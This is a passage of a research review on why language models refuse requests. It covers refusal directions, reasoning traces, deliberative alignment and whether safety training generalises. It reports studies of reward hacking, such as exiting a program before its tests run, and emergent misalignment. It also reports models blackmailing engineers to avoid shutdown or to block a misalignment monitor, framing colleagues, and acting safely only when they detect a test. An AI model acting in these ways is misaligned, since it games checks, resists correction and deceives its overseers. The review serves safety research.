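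The separation may also exist only in some models. Turning off the equivalent neurons reduced the preference for refusal words by 61% in Qwen3-4B, 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of another Qwen model and found that the base version already had a weak preference for refusal. They attribute the warnings that remained after the neurons were turned off to pretraining. This is plausible, but the experiment with Qwen3-4B shows only that the warnings don't depend on those neurons.

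A model may also refuse for different reasons, such as that a request is harmful, that it lacks some ability or that the question is incomplete. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, derived directions from 11 sets of prompts covering such cases. The directions typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

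A researcher can make a model refuse a request for a poison by shifting its internal states along a direction that comes from incomplete questions. The refusal would pass a safety test, even though the harmfulness of the request didn't cause it.

### What interventions can establish

Detectors alone can't show that a model uses what it registers, so researchers also intervene on the activations. One common test runs the model on a harmful prompt but replaces the activations at one layer with those from a harmless prompt. Let $g$ be the model's preference for refusing over complying, measured from the scores it gives to the first word. The effect of the layer is

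$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{swapped}} - g_{\text{harmful}}}{g_{\text{harmless}} - g_{\text{harmful}}}$$

If $g$ is 8 for the harmful prompt, −4 for the harmless one and 5 after the swap, then $\Delta = (5-8)/(-4-8) = 0.25$, so the swap moves the model a quarter of the way towards compliance. This is causal evidence about that layer, but the two prompts differ in vocabulary as well as harm, and the swap transfers both differences. $\Delta$ also measures the preference for a first word, so it is subject to the problem of early-word concentration. A model that opens with a warning instead of an apology can appear to have stopped refusing.

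Different interventions can also point to different layers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found that swaps had their largest effects in late layers, but pushing the reasoning-trained Gemma towards refusal worked better in earlier layers, where it reduced attack success by 18.8 points, compared with 5.8 points in the late ones. Pushing can also damage a model. As they pushed the Llama with plain fine-tuning harder along its refusal direction, its accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% and then to zero, and a model's behaviour in that state is little evidence of how it normally decides whether to refuse. Even without any intervention, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance when a test was repeated on one Gemma model.

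An intervention can show that an internal signal causes refusal without showing what the signal represents. Pushing a model along a harmfulness direction will produce refusals, and the model may call the request harmful when asked, whether the direction tracks real harm or only trigger cues. The matched prompts that separate the cue rule from the intent rule could help distinguish these possibilities, since a signal that tracks harm should stay high when alarming words are removed from a harmful request and stay low when they are added to a harmless one.

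### From small models to frontier models

Most of these results come from models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, but Chua and colleagues also applied HARC to Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. With HARC, three of the four attacks on the larger Llama succeeded less than 1% of the time, and the code attack's success rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2%. The layers that best separated the two directions were at about the same relative depth as in the 8-billion-parameter version. This is decent evidence that the separation isn't confined to small models, though both large models belong to the same families as the small ones and are now old.

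Developers have also found harm signals in their own production models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes a simple detector that reads Claude Sonnet 4's activations and resists attacks nearly as well as separate language models trained as classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that similar detectors can use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to identify requests for help with cyberattacks, but that those trained on short inputs fail on long ones.

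These detectors confirm that information about harm is readable in much larger systems. They don't show whether Claude or Gemini uses that information when it refuses, and the failures on long inputs suggest that a direction found under one set of conditions may not represent the same thing under another. Results from the small models also differ on what refusals depend on, so there is no single result to extend to larger models. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and that text can change the internal signals before the answer begins.

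Only the developers of a closed model can intervene on its activations, and they also have its weights from before and after safety training. They could run Reblitz-Richardson's comparison on a frontier model to find out whether its refusals depend on more than a narrow signal of harm.

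## Do models that reason before answering refuse for the right reasons?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, seems to show a model's reasons directly. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's assistant for a summary for a school report. The assistant writes in its trace that the customer needs the plot but may not have read the last chapter, and then leaves out the murderer's name. It appears to have withheld the name for the right reason.

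The trace adds a step between the request and the answer. If $x$ is the request, $c$ a trace and $y$ the answer, then

$$p_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{c} p_\theta(c\mid x)\; p_\theta(y\mid x, c)$$

Here $p_\theta(c\mid x)$ is the probability of writing a trace, and $p_\theta(y\mid x,c)$ is the probability of the answer given that trace. If the assistant notes the risk of a spoiler in 90% of its traces, and refuses after 80% of those and 30% of the others, it refuses 75% of the time. Training can raise that figure by making the assistant note the risk more often or refuse more often after noting it. The answer also depends directly on $x$, so a word such as "murderer" can trigger a refusal whatever the trace contains.

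### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way of training a model to recall a written safety policy and apply it before answering. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gives the model requests with the relevant parts of the policy, and the model writes reasoning traces that refer to the policy, followed by answers. Another model, which can also see the policy, filters out the poor examples.

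OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, traces and answers. The model therefore has to learn the policy's content as well as how to apply it. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policy scores the results. Active Attacks also deletes an instruction before training, but its model learns only from the refusals.

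Earlier methods used written policies only to label training examples, so the model had to infer the rules from the labels. In OpenAI's illustration of the new method, o1 receives a request in a simple cipher. In its trace, o1 decodes the request, notes that the user wants payments the police can't follow, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and concludes that it should refuse.

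OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1 gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4o, refused fewer harmless requests, and generalised well to safety tests unlike its training data. But the two models differed in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training. And o1 still answered many harmful requests when they were phrased in the past tense.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested a common variant in which weaker models without reasoning training learn from reasoning traces written by stronger reasoning models. They combined seven teachers with six students of up to 14 billion parameters. An attacker that kept revising its requests succeeded 68% of the time against the ordinary version of Qwen 2.5 7B and 18% of the time against the version with deliberative alignment. For Llama 3.2 1B, the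 rate fell only from 88% to 68%. The adaptive test included only these two students, so the evidence for calling the alignment "deep" is limited.

Pathmanathan and Huang saw this uncertainty when they drew eight answers to each harmful request. On many of the requests where a student had failed, more than half of its answers were safe. The harmful answers usually included reasoning too. The students had learned to write about safety, but whether they refused still depended on chance.

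The researchers then had a program pick, from each set of eight, the answer whose internal activations differed most between the student and its original version. This cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests. They conclude that unsafe answers come from behaviour the student kept from before the training. That is plausible, but the training changed refusals more than anything else, so the measure may only distinguish refusals from answers. The selection also lowered scores by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, losses that seem too large to call minimal, as Pathmanathan and Huang do.

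### Safe answers from traces that miss the risk

A model can also refuse a harmful request without identifying what is wrong with it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, called this superficial safety alignment and built a test for it. They gave 2,000 requests to 19 reasoning models, five times each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe and whether its reasoning trace correctly identified all the risks. On a sample of 2,000 answers, these judgments matched human experts' 93.7% of the time.

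DeepSeek-R1 gave safe answers 94.6% of the time, but only 38.0% of its reasoning traces identified the risks correctly, which was the best result of any model tested. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave safe answers 98.3% of the time, but 30.8% of its traces identified the risks correctly. The table shows DeepSeek-R1's results for the three kinds of request in the test. The numbers of requests were calculated from the reported percentages.

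| Category | Typical error in the trace | Requests | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-sensitivity | Treats a harmless part of the request as dangerous | 200 | 52.7% |
| Cognitive shortcut | Finds the obvious risk and misses others | 1,200 | 20.8% |
| Risk omission | Misses a subtle risk | 600 | 67.5% |

The headline score is low partly because most of the requests belong to the hardest category. If each category counted equally, DeepSeek-R1 would have scored 47%. Zheng and colleagues also kept only requests on which at least three of five models had shown the problem. Those five models, including DeepSeek-R1, were among the 19 in the final test. The scores therefore don't measure how often models miss risks in ordinary use.

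The scoring of cognitive shortcuts is also strict. If someone asks for help with two crimes at once, either one is reason enough to refuse, so a model that stops after considering the first hasn't decided badly. In one debatable example from the paper, a user who claims to run a growing drug business asks how to launder money and how to ship restricted items legally. Zheng and colleagues call the model over-sensitive for treating the shipping question as part of a crime, but many people would be just as suspicious.

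Their fine-tuning experiment tests more directly what safety training changes. They trained Qwen3 models of six sizes on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples with reasoning traces that spell out the risks. In the smallest model, safe answers rose from 41% to 81%, but correct traces rose only from 6% to 17%. The largest model already gave safe answers, and its correct traces rose from 34.0% to 36.5%. After training, it missed fewer subtle risks but treated more harmless material as dangerous.

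### Unsafe traces

Some researchers use "superficial safety alignment" for a different failure, in which the trace contains harmful material but the answer doesn't. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, call this a leak. They call a case an escape when the trace looks harmless but the answer is harmful, and unsafe when both are harmful. They collected traces and answers from 15 models on 41,000 prompts each. Two language models scored each trace and each answer from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles, and the researchers counted a trace or answer as harmful if its average score on any principle was 4 or more.

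In all 15 models, the traces were more harmful than the answers on average, but the largest difference was only 0.028 points on the five-point scale. Most prompts produced no serious failures in any model, which keeps the averages close together. The serious failures were concentrated in three small models.

A leak is dangerous if users can read the trace or software passes it on, but it is weak evidence of bad reasoning. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model is asked about poisoning someone's food. It works through practical details of the crime in its trace, then decides to refuse and suggests a crisis line in its answer. The trace is dangerous to publish, but it shows that the model understood the request. An escape is stronger evidence of bad reasoning, because the trace gives no sign that the model considered the harm it was about to do.

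### The refusal cliff

A trace can also identify the harm correctly and lead to a harmful answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for the point where such models go wrong. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the activations in a model's last layer, using 256 examples drawn from refusals of AdvBench requests and answers from an ordinary chat dataset:

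$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h_j) = \sigma(w^\top h_j + b)$$

Here $h_j$ is the model's activations at token $j$, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, which the researchers call the refusal score.

Yin and colleagues computed this score for every token of a trace. In models that often failed safety tests, such as small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the score rose and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop.

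When the researchers made the model stop reasoning early and answer at once, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. They traced much of the drop to a few attention heads in the later layers. Turning off the 3% of heads that most reduced the score brought attack success below 10%, which is causal evidence that those heads suppress refusals.

Yin and colleagues interpret a high probe score during the reasoning as an intention to refuse. But the probe's training examples differ in subject as well as outcome, so the probe may partly detect harmful subject matter. If so, the model detects the harm and answers anyway, as Zhao and colleagues found in models that don't write reasoning traces.

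Developers can also use the drop to choose training data. Yin and colleagues scored each harmful request by subtracting the final value from the plateau, so a request with a plateau of 0.9 and a final value of 0.2 scores 0.7. They then fine-tuned two models on the 700 highest-scoring examples from a set of 40,000, or about 1.7% of the usual safety data. The table shows attack success rates.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench, Llama 8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak, Llama 8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen 7B |
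|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by a judge model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The 700 examples removed most of the failures, though the full set left far fewer on WildJailbreak. The models probably didn't learn what harm is from so little data, so the repair seems to have made them act on a representation of harm they already had. The comparison doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples, so it doesn't show that choosing by the size of the drop mattered. It also doesn't include harmless requests that look harmful, so the repaired models may have become too quick to refuse.

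### Can a model that answers safely judge an answer?

If a model refuses because it understands what makes an answer harmful, it should also be able to recognise harmful answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), using three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They gave each model a set of safety rules, a request and an answer, and asked it to decide whether the answer was safe. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine how often a model's flags are right with how many of the relevant cases it catches.

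| Model | Random guessing | Before safety training | After STAR-1 | After reinforcement learning | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 62.4 | 48.4 | 32.2 | 54.7 | 85.9 |
| Llama 8B | 63.8 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 64.7 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 60.4 | 71.1 | 53.9 | 73.4 | 89.3 |

STAR-1 training made the models' own answers much safer but made all three models worse at judging answers, with scores below random guessing. This doesn't necessarily mean they lost knowledge about harm. A model can score below chance because it leans too heavily towards one verdict, and training on requests alone may not prepare a model to judge answers.

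The last column comes from SInternal, the critique-writing method in ReSI's pool. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote critiques and verdicts on each model's answers, about 6,000 in all, and the model trained only on these. Claude also supplied the correct verdicts for the table's test, so the high scores may partly reflect learning to agree with Claude.

Learning to judge also made the models answer more safely. The 14-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 44.4% to 6.8%, compared with 18.4% after training on STAR-1. On Fortress, a set of attacks that wasn't in the training data, the rate fell from 52.6% to 19.2%, compared with 28.2% after STAR-1 training. The model also answered slightly more of XSTest's harmless requests than before. But on plain harmful requests, training on STAR-1 worked as well or better for all three models.

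When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on verdicts alone, its failure rate on Fortress was 46.8%, barely better than with no safety training. Training it on critiques without verdicts lowered the rate to 18.8%. The critiques' explanations of why a particular answer would be harmful seem to have produced most of the protection against unfamiliar attacks, though critiques also give the model many more words to learn from than verdicts do.

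Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to check their own answers as they reasoned. The share of traces with such a check rose from 16.0% before training to 50.4% after, and 99.2% of the answers that followed a check were safe. But we can infer from these figures that the share of safe answers also rose among those with no written check, from about 17% to 58%. Part of the improvement therefore came from something that didn't appear in the traces.

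SInternal was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. H-CoT, the attack that interferes with written reasoning, succeeded every time against the original 14-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded 62% of the time against the model that started from SInternal and 92% to 98% of the time against those that started elsewhere. That is the largest difference between the methods, but even the best one failed against H-CoT most of the time.

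### Rewarding the reasoning

Instead of adding a judging task, developers can reward good safety reasoning directly. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, start from the idea that a complicated attack needs more safety reasoning than a simple one. They represent a request as an average of one harmful concept, $c_0$, and $k$ harmless ones:

$$x_0 = \frac{1}{k+1}\,(c_0 + c_1 + \cdots + c_k)$$

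With nine harmless concepts, the harmful one makes up a tenth of the request. Under these assumptions, Wei and colleagues prove that the number of safety-related steps a model needs before refusing grows at least in proportion to $k$.

Their measurements of Qwen3-1.7B are consistent with this. On the simplest attacks in one test set, safety-related text made up 55% of the traces that led to refusals and 27% of those that led to harmful answers. On the most complicated attacks, the shares were 25% and 6%. The text may not have caused the refusals, though, since a model about to refuse will write more about safety than one working on the task.

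RAPO first trains the model to begin each reasoning trace with a paragraph about safety. During reinforcement learning, a judge model rewards that paragraph if its depth suits the complexity of the request, and gives no reward if the paragraph is too shallow or too long. A second reward depends on whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, reward the model's internal state instead. Their method, CRAFT, first trains the model so that safe, unsafe and doubtful traces produce clearly different activations at the end of the reasoning. It then rewards activations close to those of safe traces, as well as safe answers and agreement between the two. The reward for agreement is

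$$R_{\text{cons}} = 1 - |p_z - p_y|$$

where $p_z$ is the probability of safety according to the activations and $p_y$ is the probability according to an outside judge of the answer. If the answer looks 90% safe and the activations only 30% safe, the reward is 0.4.

| | RAPO | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded in the reasoning | Written discussion of safety that suits the request | Activations like those of safe traces |
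| Attacks, before and after | WildJailbreak success on Qwen3-8B: 62.3% → 7.4% | JailbreakBench harm score for answers on Qwen3-4B: 0.370 → 0.056 |
| Unsafe reasoning, before and after | Not scored separately | JailbreakBench, Qwen3-4B: 0.687 → 0.165 |
| Other effects | XSTest requests answered: 99.2% → 90.4% | Average on mathematics and coding: 0.569 → 0.602 |

The RAPO and CRAFT results come from different models and measures, so they don't show which method is better. Both methods beat IPO, an earlier method that replaces unsafe steps in a reasoning trace with safer ones. RAPO beat it by more, with an attack success rate of 7.4% against IPO's 16.9%. But RAPO also made the model refuse nearly one in ten of XSTest's harmless requests, and CRAFT's main experiments didn't measure over-refusal.

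It is less certain that RAPO worked because it rewarded the reasoning. On Qwen3-1.7B, the initial training cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 70.9% to 36.1%. In what appears to be a test of each reward alone, the reward for reasoning lowered it only to 34.4%, while the reward for answers lowered it to 22.3%. Both together lowered it to 15.8%. Better safety paragraphs seem to have helped mainly when training also rewarded the answers.

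Luo and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, CRAFT's rewards rule out models whose answers look safe while their internal states look unsafe. One assumption is that the model can slightly change its final activations without changing anything it writes. Such a model could earn the reward for agreement between its internal states and its answers by adjusting those activations, without changing how it reasons. The experiments are better evidence than the proof, because an outside judge also found much less unsafe content in the written reasoning traces. However, a trace can lose its harmful wording without the model reasoning any better about harm.

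### Do traces show a model's real reasons?

All these conclusions depend on how faithful the traces are, meaning how well they reflect what produced the answer. The usual test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B and its trace doesn't mention the professor, the trace counts as unfaithful.

*Lie to Me* (2026) applied hint tests to several families of reasoning models. Overall, 69.7% of traces were faithful by one scoring method and 82.6% by another. The models mentioned the hint far less often in their final answers. By a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its traces and none of its answers. The explanation in a refusal may therefore be much worse evidence of a model's reasons than the trace before it.

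A trace can also leave out an influence without being false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava ran hint tests on three small models and, as in earlier work, counted at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. To check whether those traces still affected the answers, they replaced each trace with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also found that a trace could carry part of a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint.

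Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They report that a model often mentions the hint if it gets more attempts. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if each trace had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time, and the traces that omitted it could still mislead a reader. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra attempts made little difference.

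These experiments used quiz questions, but refusals can have the same problem. A bookshop assistant that follows the cue rule could react to the word "murderer", write a sensible paragraph about spoilers, and refuse. Deliberative alignment makes such a paragraph more likely because it trains the model to write about the policy. The trace would look like good reasoning, but the assistant would still reveal the ending to the customer who wants a party costume.

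A model can also make a sound decision but write a poor trace. Activations measured at the end of a request show that a model can detect harm before it writes anything, and a short trace may leave out most of what it detected. In the last round of RAPO's training, Qwen3-1.7B judged its own safety paragraphs and rated 76% of them too shallow. It still resisted 84% of the WildJailbreak attacks. Its ratings may be unreliable because it is a very small model, but it clearly could refuse without writing a paragraph that it would rate as adequate.

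Reasoning traces influence refusals in at least some models. The H-CoT jailbreak works by interfering with the reasoning, and Yin and colleagues made models refuse more often by cutting it short. A tester could therefore delete the sentence in a trace that identifies the harm and let the model continue. If the model no longer refuses, it was relying on that sentence. If it still refuses, it may have detected the harm before it began to write, or it may be reacting to an alarming word, and the tester would have to reword the request to find out which.

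## Can safety training leave bad behaviour in place outside the contexts it covers?

Refusing harmful requests is only part of safe behaviour. Many models now work as agents, using tools such as email and file systems to carry out long tasks. An agent that writes to a bookshop's suppliers could lie to one of them even if nobody had asked for anything harmful. Red-team data consists largely of conversations, so a model might learn to behave well in conversation and still behave badly as an agent.

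Researchers usually study this by training a model to misbehave and then trying to train the misbehaviour away. These experiments show what can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary models.

### Chat tests and agentic tests

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through invented documents or the prompt, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat ends the program before any test can run, so no test fails. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking because the model earns a high score without doing the task.

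The models that learned to cheat also began to do other bad things, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to undermine oversight. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on agentic tests. A model that had misbehaved in 20 of 100 agentic tasks, for instance, might still have misbehaved in 14. More varied safety training worked better, and *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) lists it among the successful remedies in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study.

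Outside researchers can't repeat this exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeats the first half of the experiment with open models. The table shows some of its most misaligned runs. In the monitoring test, the model can use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would detect misalignment. In the colleague test, a trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules.

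| Model | Source of the cheats | Chat questions | Monitoring test | Colleague test | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 2.1% | 1% | 18% | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 1.3% | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 1.2% | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 2.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 2.1% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |

These models had no safety training after they learned to cheat, but they already did much worse on at least one agentic test than on the chat questions. So part of the difference between chat and agentic results can come from the tests themselves. This doesn't explain Anthropic's 70%, which compares an agentic test result with an earlier result on the same test.

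Reward hacking doesn't always lead to broader misalignment. With the cheats described in its prompt, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat but became barely more misaligned. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with that prompt, the model became less misaligned. In 2026, another group trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wider range of coding tasks. Both models cheated often but showed almost no broader misalignment.

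In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect with Llama-3.3-70B. Its misalignment rose as it learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Most of the increase was prevented by inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, so cheating no longer meant defying the developers.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this view beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then gave favourable descriptions of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Its answers in conversation were a poor guide to its behaviour, as with the charter-trained models that chose ships.

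### Conditional misalignment

Differences much smaller than the one between a chat and an agentic task can also bring out bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for bad behaviour that is absent on standard tests but appears when the prompt shares cues with certain training data.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and insecure code, which contains security flaws that the model doesn't mention. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. In half of the tests, they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers with and without that instruction.

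| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A developer who used only the plain questions would have found almost nothing wrong. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% made little difference to GPT-4o's answers in the Python format. The model seems to have learned from the good examples how to behave in chats, while still following the bad ones in anything that looked like code.

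The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

A developer who found such a problem would probably try to fix it by training the model on more good examples. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of good conduct in chats. It then gave misaligned answers close to 0% of the time on the plain questions and 0.41% of the time in the Python format. The researchers asked three models eight questions 100 times each, so 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400.

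The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so some of the bad behaviour survived the repair. But the repair also worked surprisingly well outside chats. In earlier work, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 65% of the time when the prompt resembled code. The 10,000 examples removed nearly all of this behaviour, even though they were ordinary conversations.

Inoculation prompting can create new cues for bad behaviour. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the system prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The trained models nearly always claimed to be Hitler with that prompt and almost never did without it. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger the Hitler persona, so the models were responding to the words of the instruction more than to its meaning.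 *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that, with a related method, merely telling the model it was in "sandbox" or "simulation" mode also raised misalignment.

Two changes to the training data reduced these effects. The first was to use on-policy data, which is examples the model wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they used the same prompt with other questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. On-policy data also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B.

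The second change was to include reasoning traces. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when it trained on another model's answers and the reasoning behind them. The researchers suggest that the reasoning gives an innocent explanation for the wrong answers, such as that the user asked for them. But the rate also fell to 6.3% when they deleted the reasoning and kept the answers that followed it, so most of the improvement didn't depend on training on the reasoning.

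### Safe behaviour for one style of writing

A model can also learn to behave well only towards people who write in a certain way. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment with harmful and harmless prompts in different styles. Reinforcement learning taught the models to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely when it suggested ordinary use. For instance, a professional tester may write formally, while a customer makes typing mistakes. This is another accidental correlation in training data, but this one hides unsafe behaviour from testers.

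Eshuijs and colleagues measured a similar effect in 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They rewarded each model according to how satisfied a simulated user would be. Half the users wanted encouragement for a harmful choice or agreement with their politics, and the other half preferred sound advice or balanced answers. In two of the three test environments, the model could distinguish the groups only by their messages. After training, Llama-3.1-8B encouraged an approval-seeking user to take up smoking to stay thin, but advised a more cautious user, who was considering smoking to relieve stress, to see a doctor.

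In these two environments, larger models tended to discriminate more between the groups. The correlation between model size and the difference in harmfulness was 0.81 in one and 0.72 in the other. In the third environment, the model acted as a therapist and its prompt stated which users were vulnerable. The correlation there was −0.84, so larger models tended to be safer.

To find the cause, the researchers changed the smoking environment step by step until it resembled the therapy one. The pattern came close to the therapy result only after they also removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem better both at following an explicit warning about a vulnerable user and at noticing an unspoken sign that a user wants bad advice.

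Testing the models before training would not have revealed the danger. Three of the Qwen models treated both groups equally in the therapy environment at first, but differed greatly from one another by the end of training.

### Why missing contexts matter more than the number of examples

Suppose the bookshop's assistant could learn to be honest everywhere or only in chats. As with the cue rule and the intent rule, examples that fit both rules can't favour either one, so even a million honest chats would not help. If an assistant following the chats-only rule would be honest in only half of its emails to suppliers, each example of an honest email doubles the odds in favour of honesty everywhere, and ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024.

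A model uses the same weights in every context, so training doesn't literally choose between two rules. Examples from one context can change behaviour in another, as the 10,000 chats did for GPT-4o. But the developer can't rely on this, because behaviour in contexts the data doesn't cover depends on how the model generalises. Adding more examples of the same kind may not correct bad behaviour there.

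Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, which nobody had trained to misbehave, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to gaps in safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

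Kutasov and colleagues then changed the contexts of some safety examples while keeping the users' requests the same. They added descriptions of tools that the model didn't need and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Training on a mixture that included these examples improved behaviour on the agentic tests faster than training on the simple chats alone. The gain was small, but it came from changing the contexts, not the requests. The researchers added the tool descriptions and changed the system prompts together, so either could have caused it.

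Some contexts are harder to add to training. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning can penalise a violation only if the scoring system detects it. Suppose the bookshop's assistant can close a deal with a supplier only by revealing a customer's private message, and the scoring system wouldn't detect this. Training would then favour an assistant that keeps secrets only when it would be caught revealing them over one that always keeps them, because only the first would close the deal and earn the reward. Adding more examples in which the violation goes undetected would make this worse.

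Baum and colleagues also argue that no behavioural test can show that a model complies when unobserved, since the model may have recognised the test. There is slight evidence of such recognition. Golechha and colleagues found that telling one misaligned model it was under evaluation reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to behave well. But Baum and colleagues' argument is about proof, and a test can still provide good evidence if the model has little chance of distinguishing it from real use.

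The argument also does not settle how far good behaviour spreads in practice. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small Qwen model on tasks where breaking a stated rule, such as a limit on the use of a paid service, earned more than any permitted strategy. One version of the training rewarded only the work, while another also subtracted a penalty for any violation. Shen then tested both models on 32 unfamiliar tasks where the rules about evidence and approval could change mid-task. The model trained with the penalty finished the work without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the other.

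Good behaviour therefore carried over to a different kind of rule. Reward-only training had taught the other model to break rules, which may account for some of the 36-point gap. The new tasks also stated their rules openly, as the old ones had, and the program had checked every action for violations during training. Shen's result is encouraging for contexts like these, but it doesn't show how the model would behave in contexts where violations had gone unpunished.

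## Does teaching reasons change more than teaching refusals?

Developers can't write examples for every context in which a model will work. They might need fewer examples if the model also learned the reasons for behaving well.

A developer can put such reasons into the example answers or into separate documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues tried both after Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios. Their three main tests measured conduct rather than refusals. In each test, Claude works as an agent with a goal and discovers an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Nobody asks it to act unethically. The misconduct rate is the share of runs in which it does, averaged over the three tests.

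### Good behaviour with and without reasons

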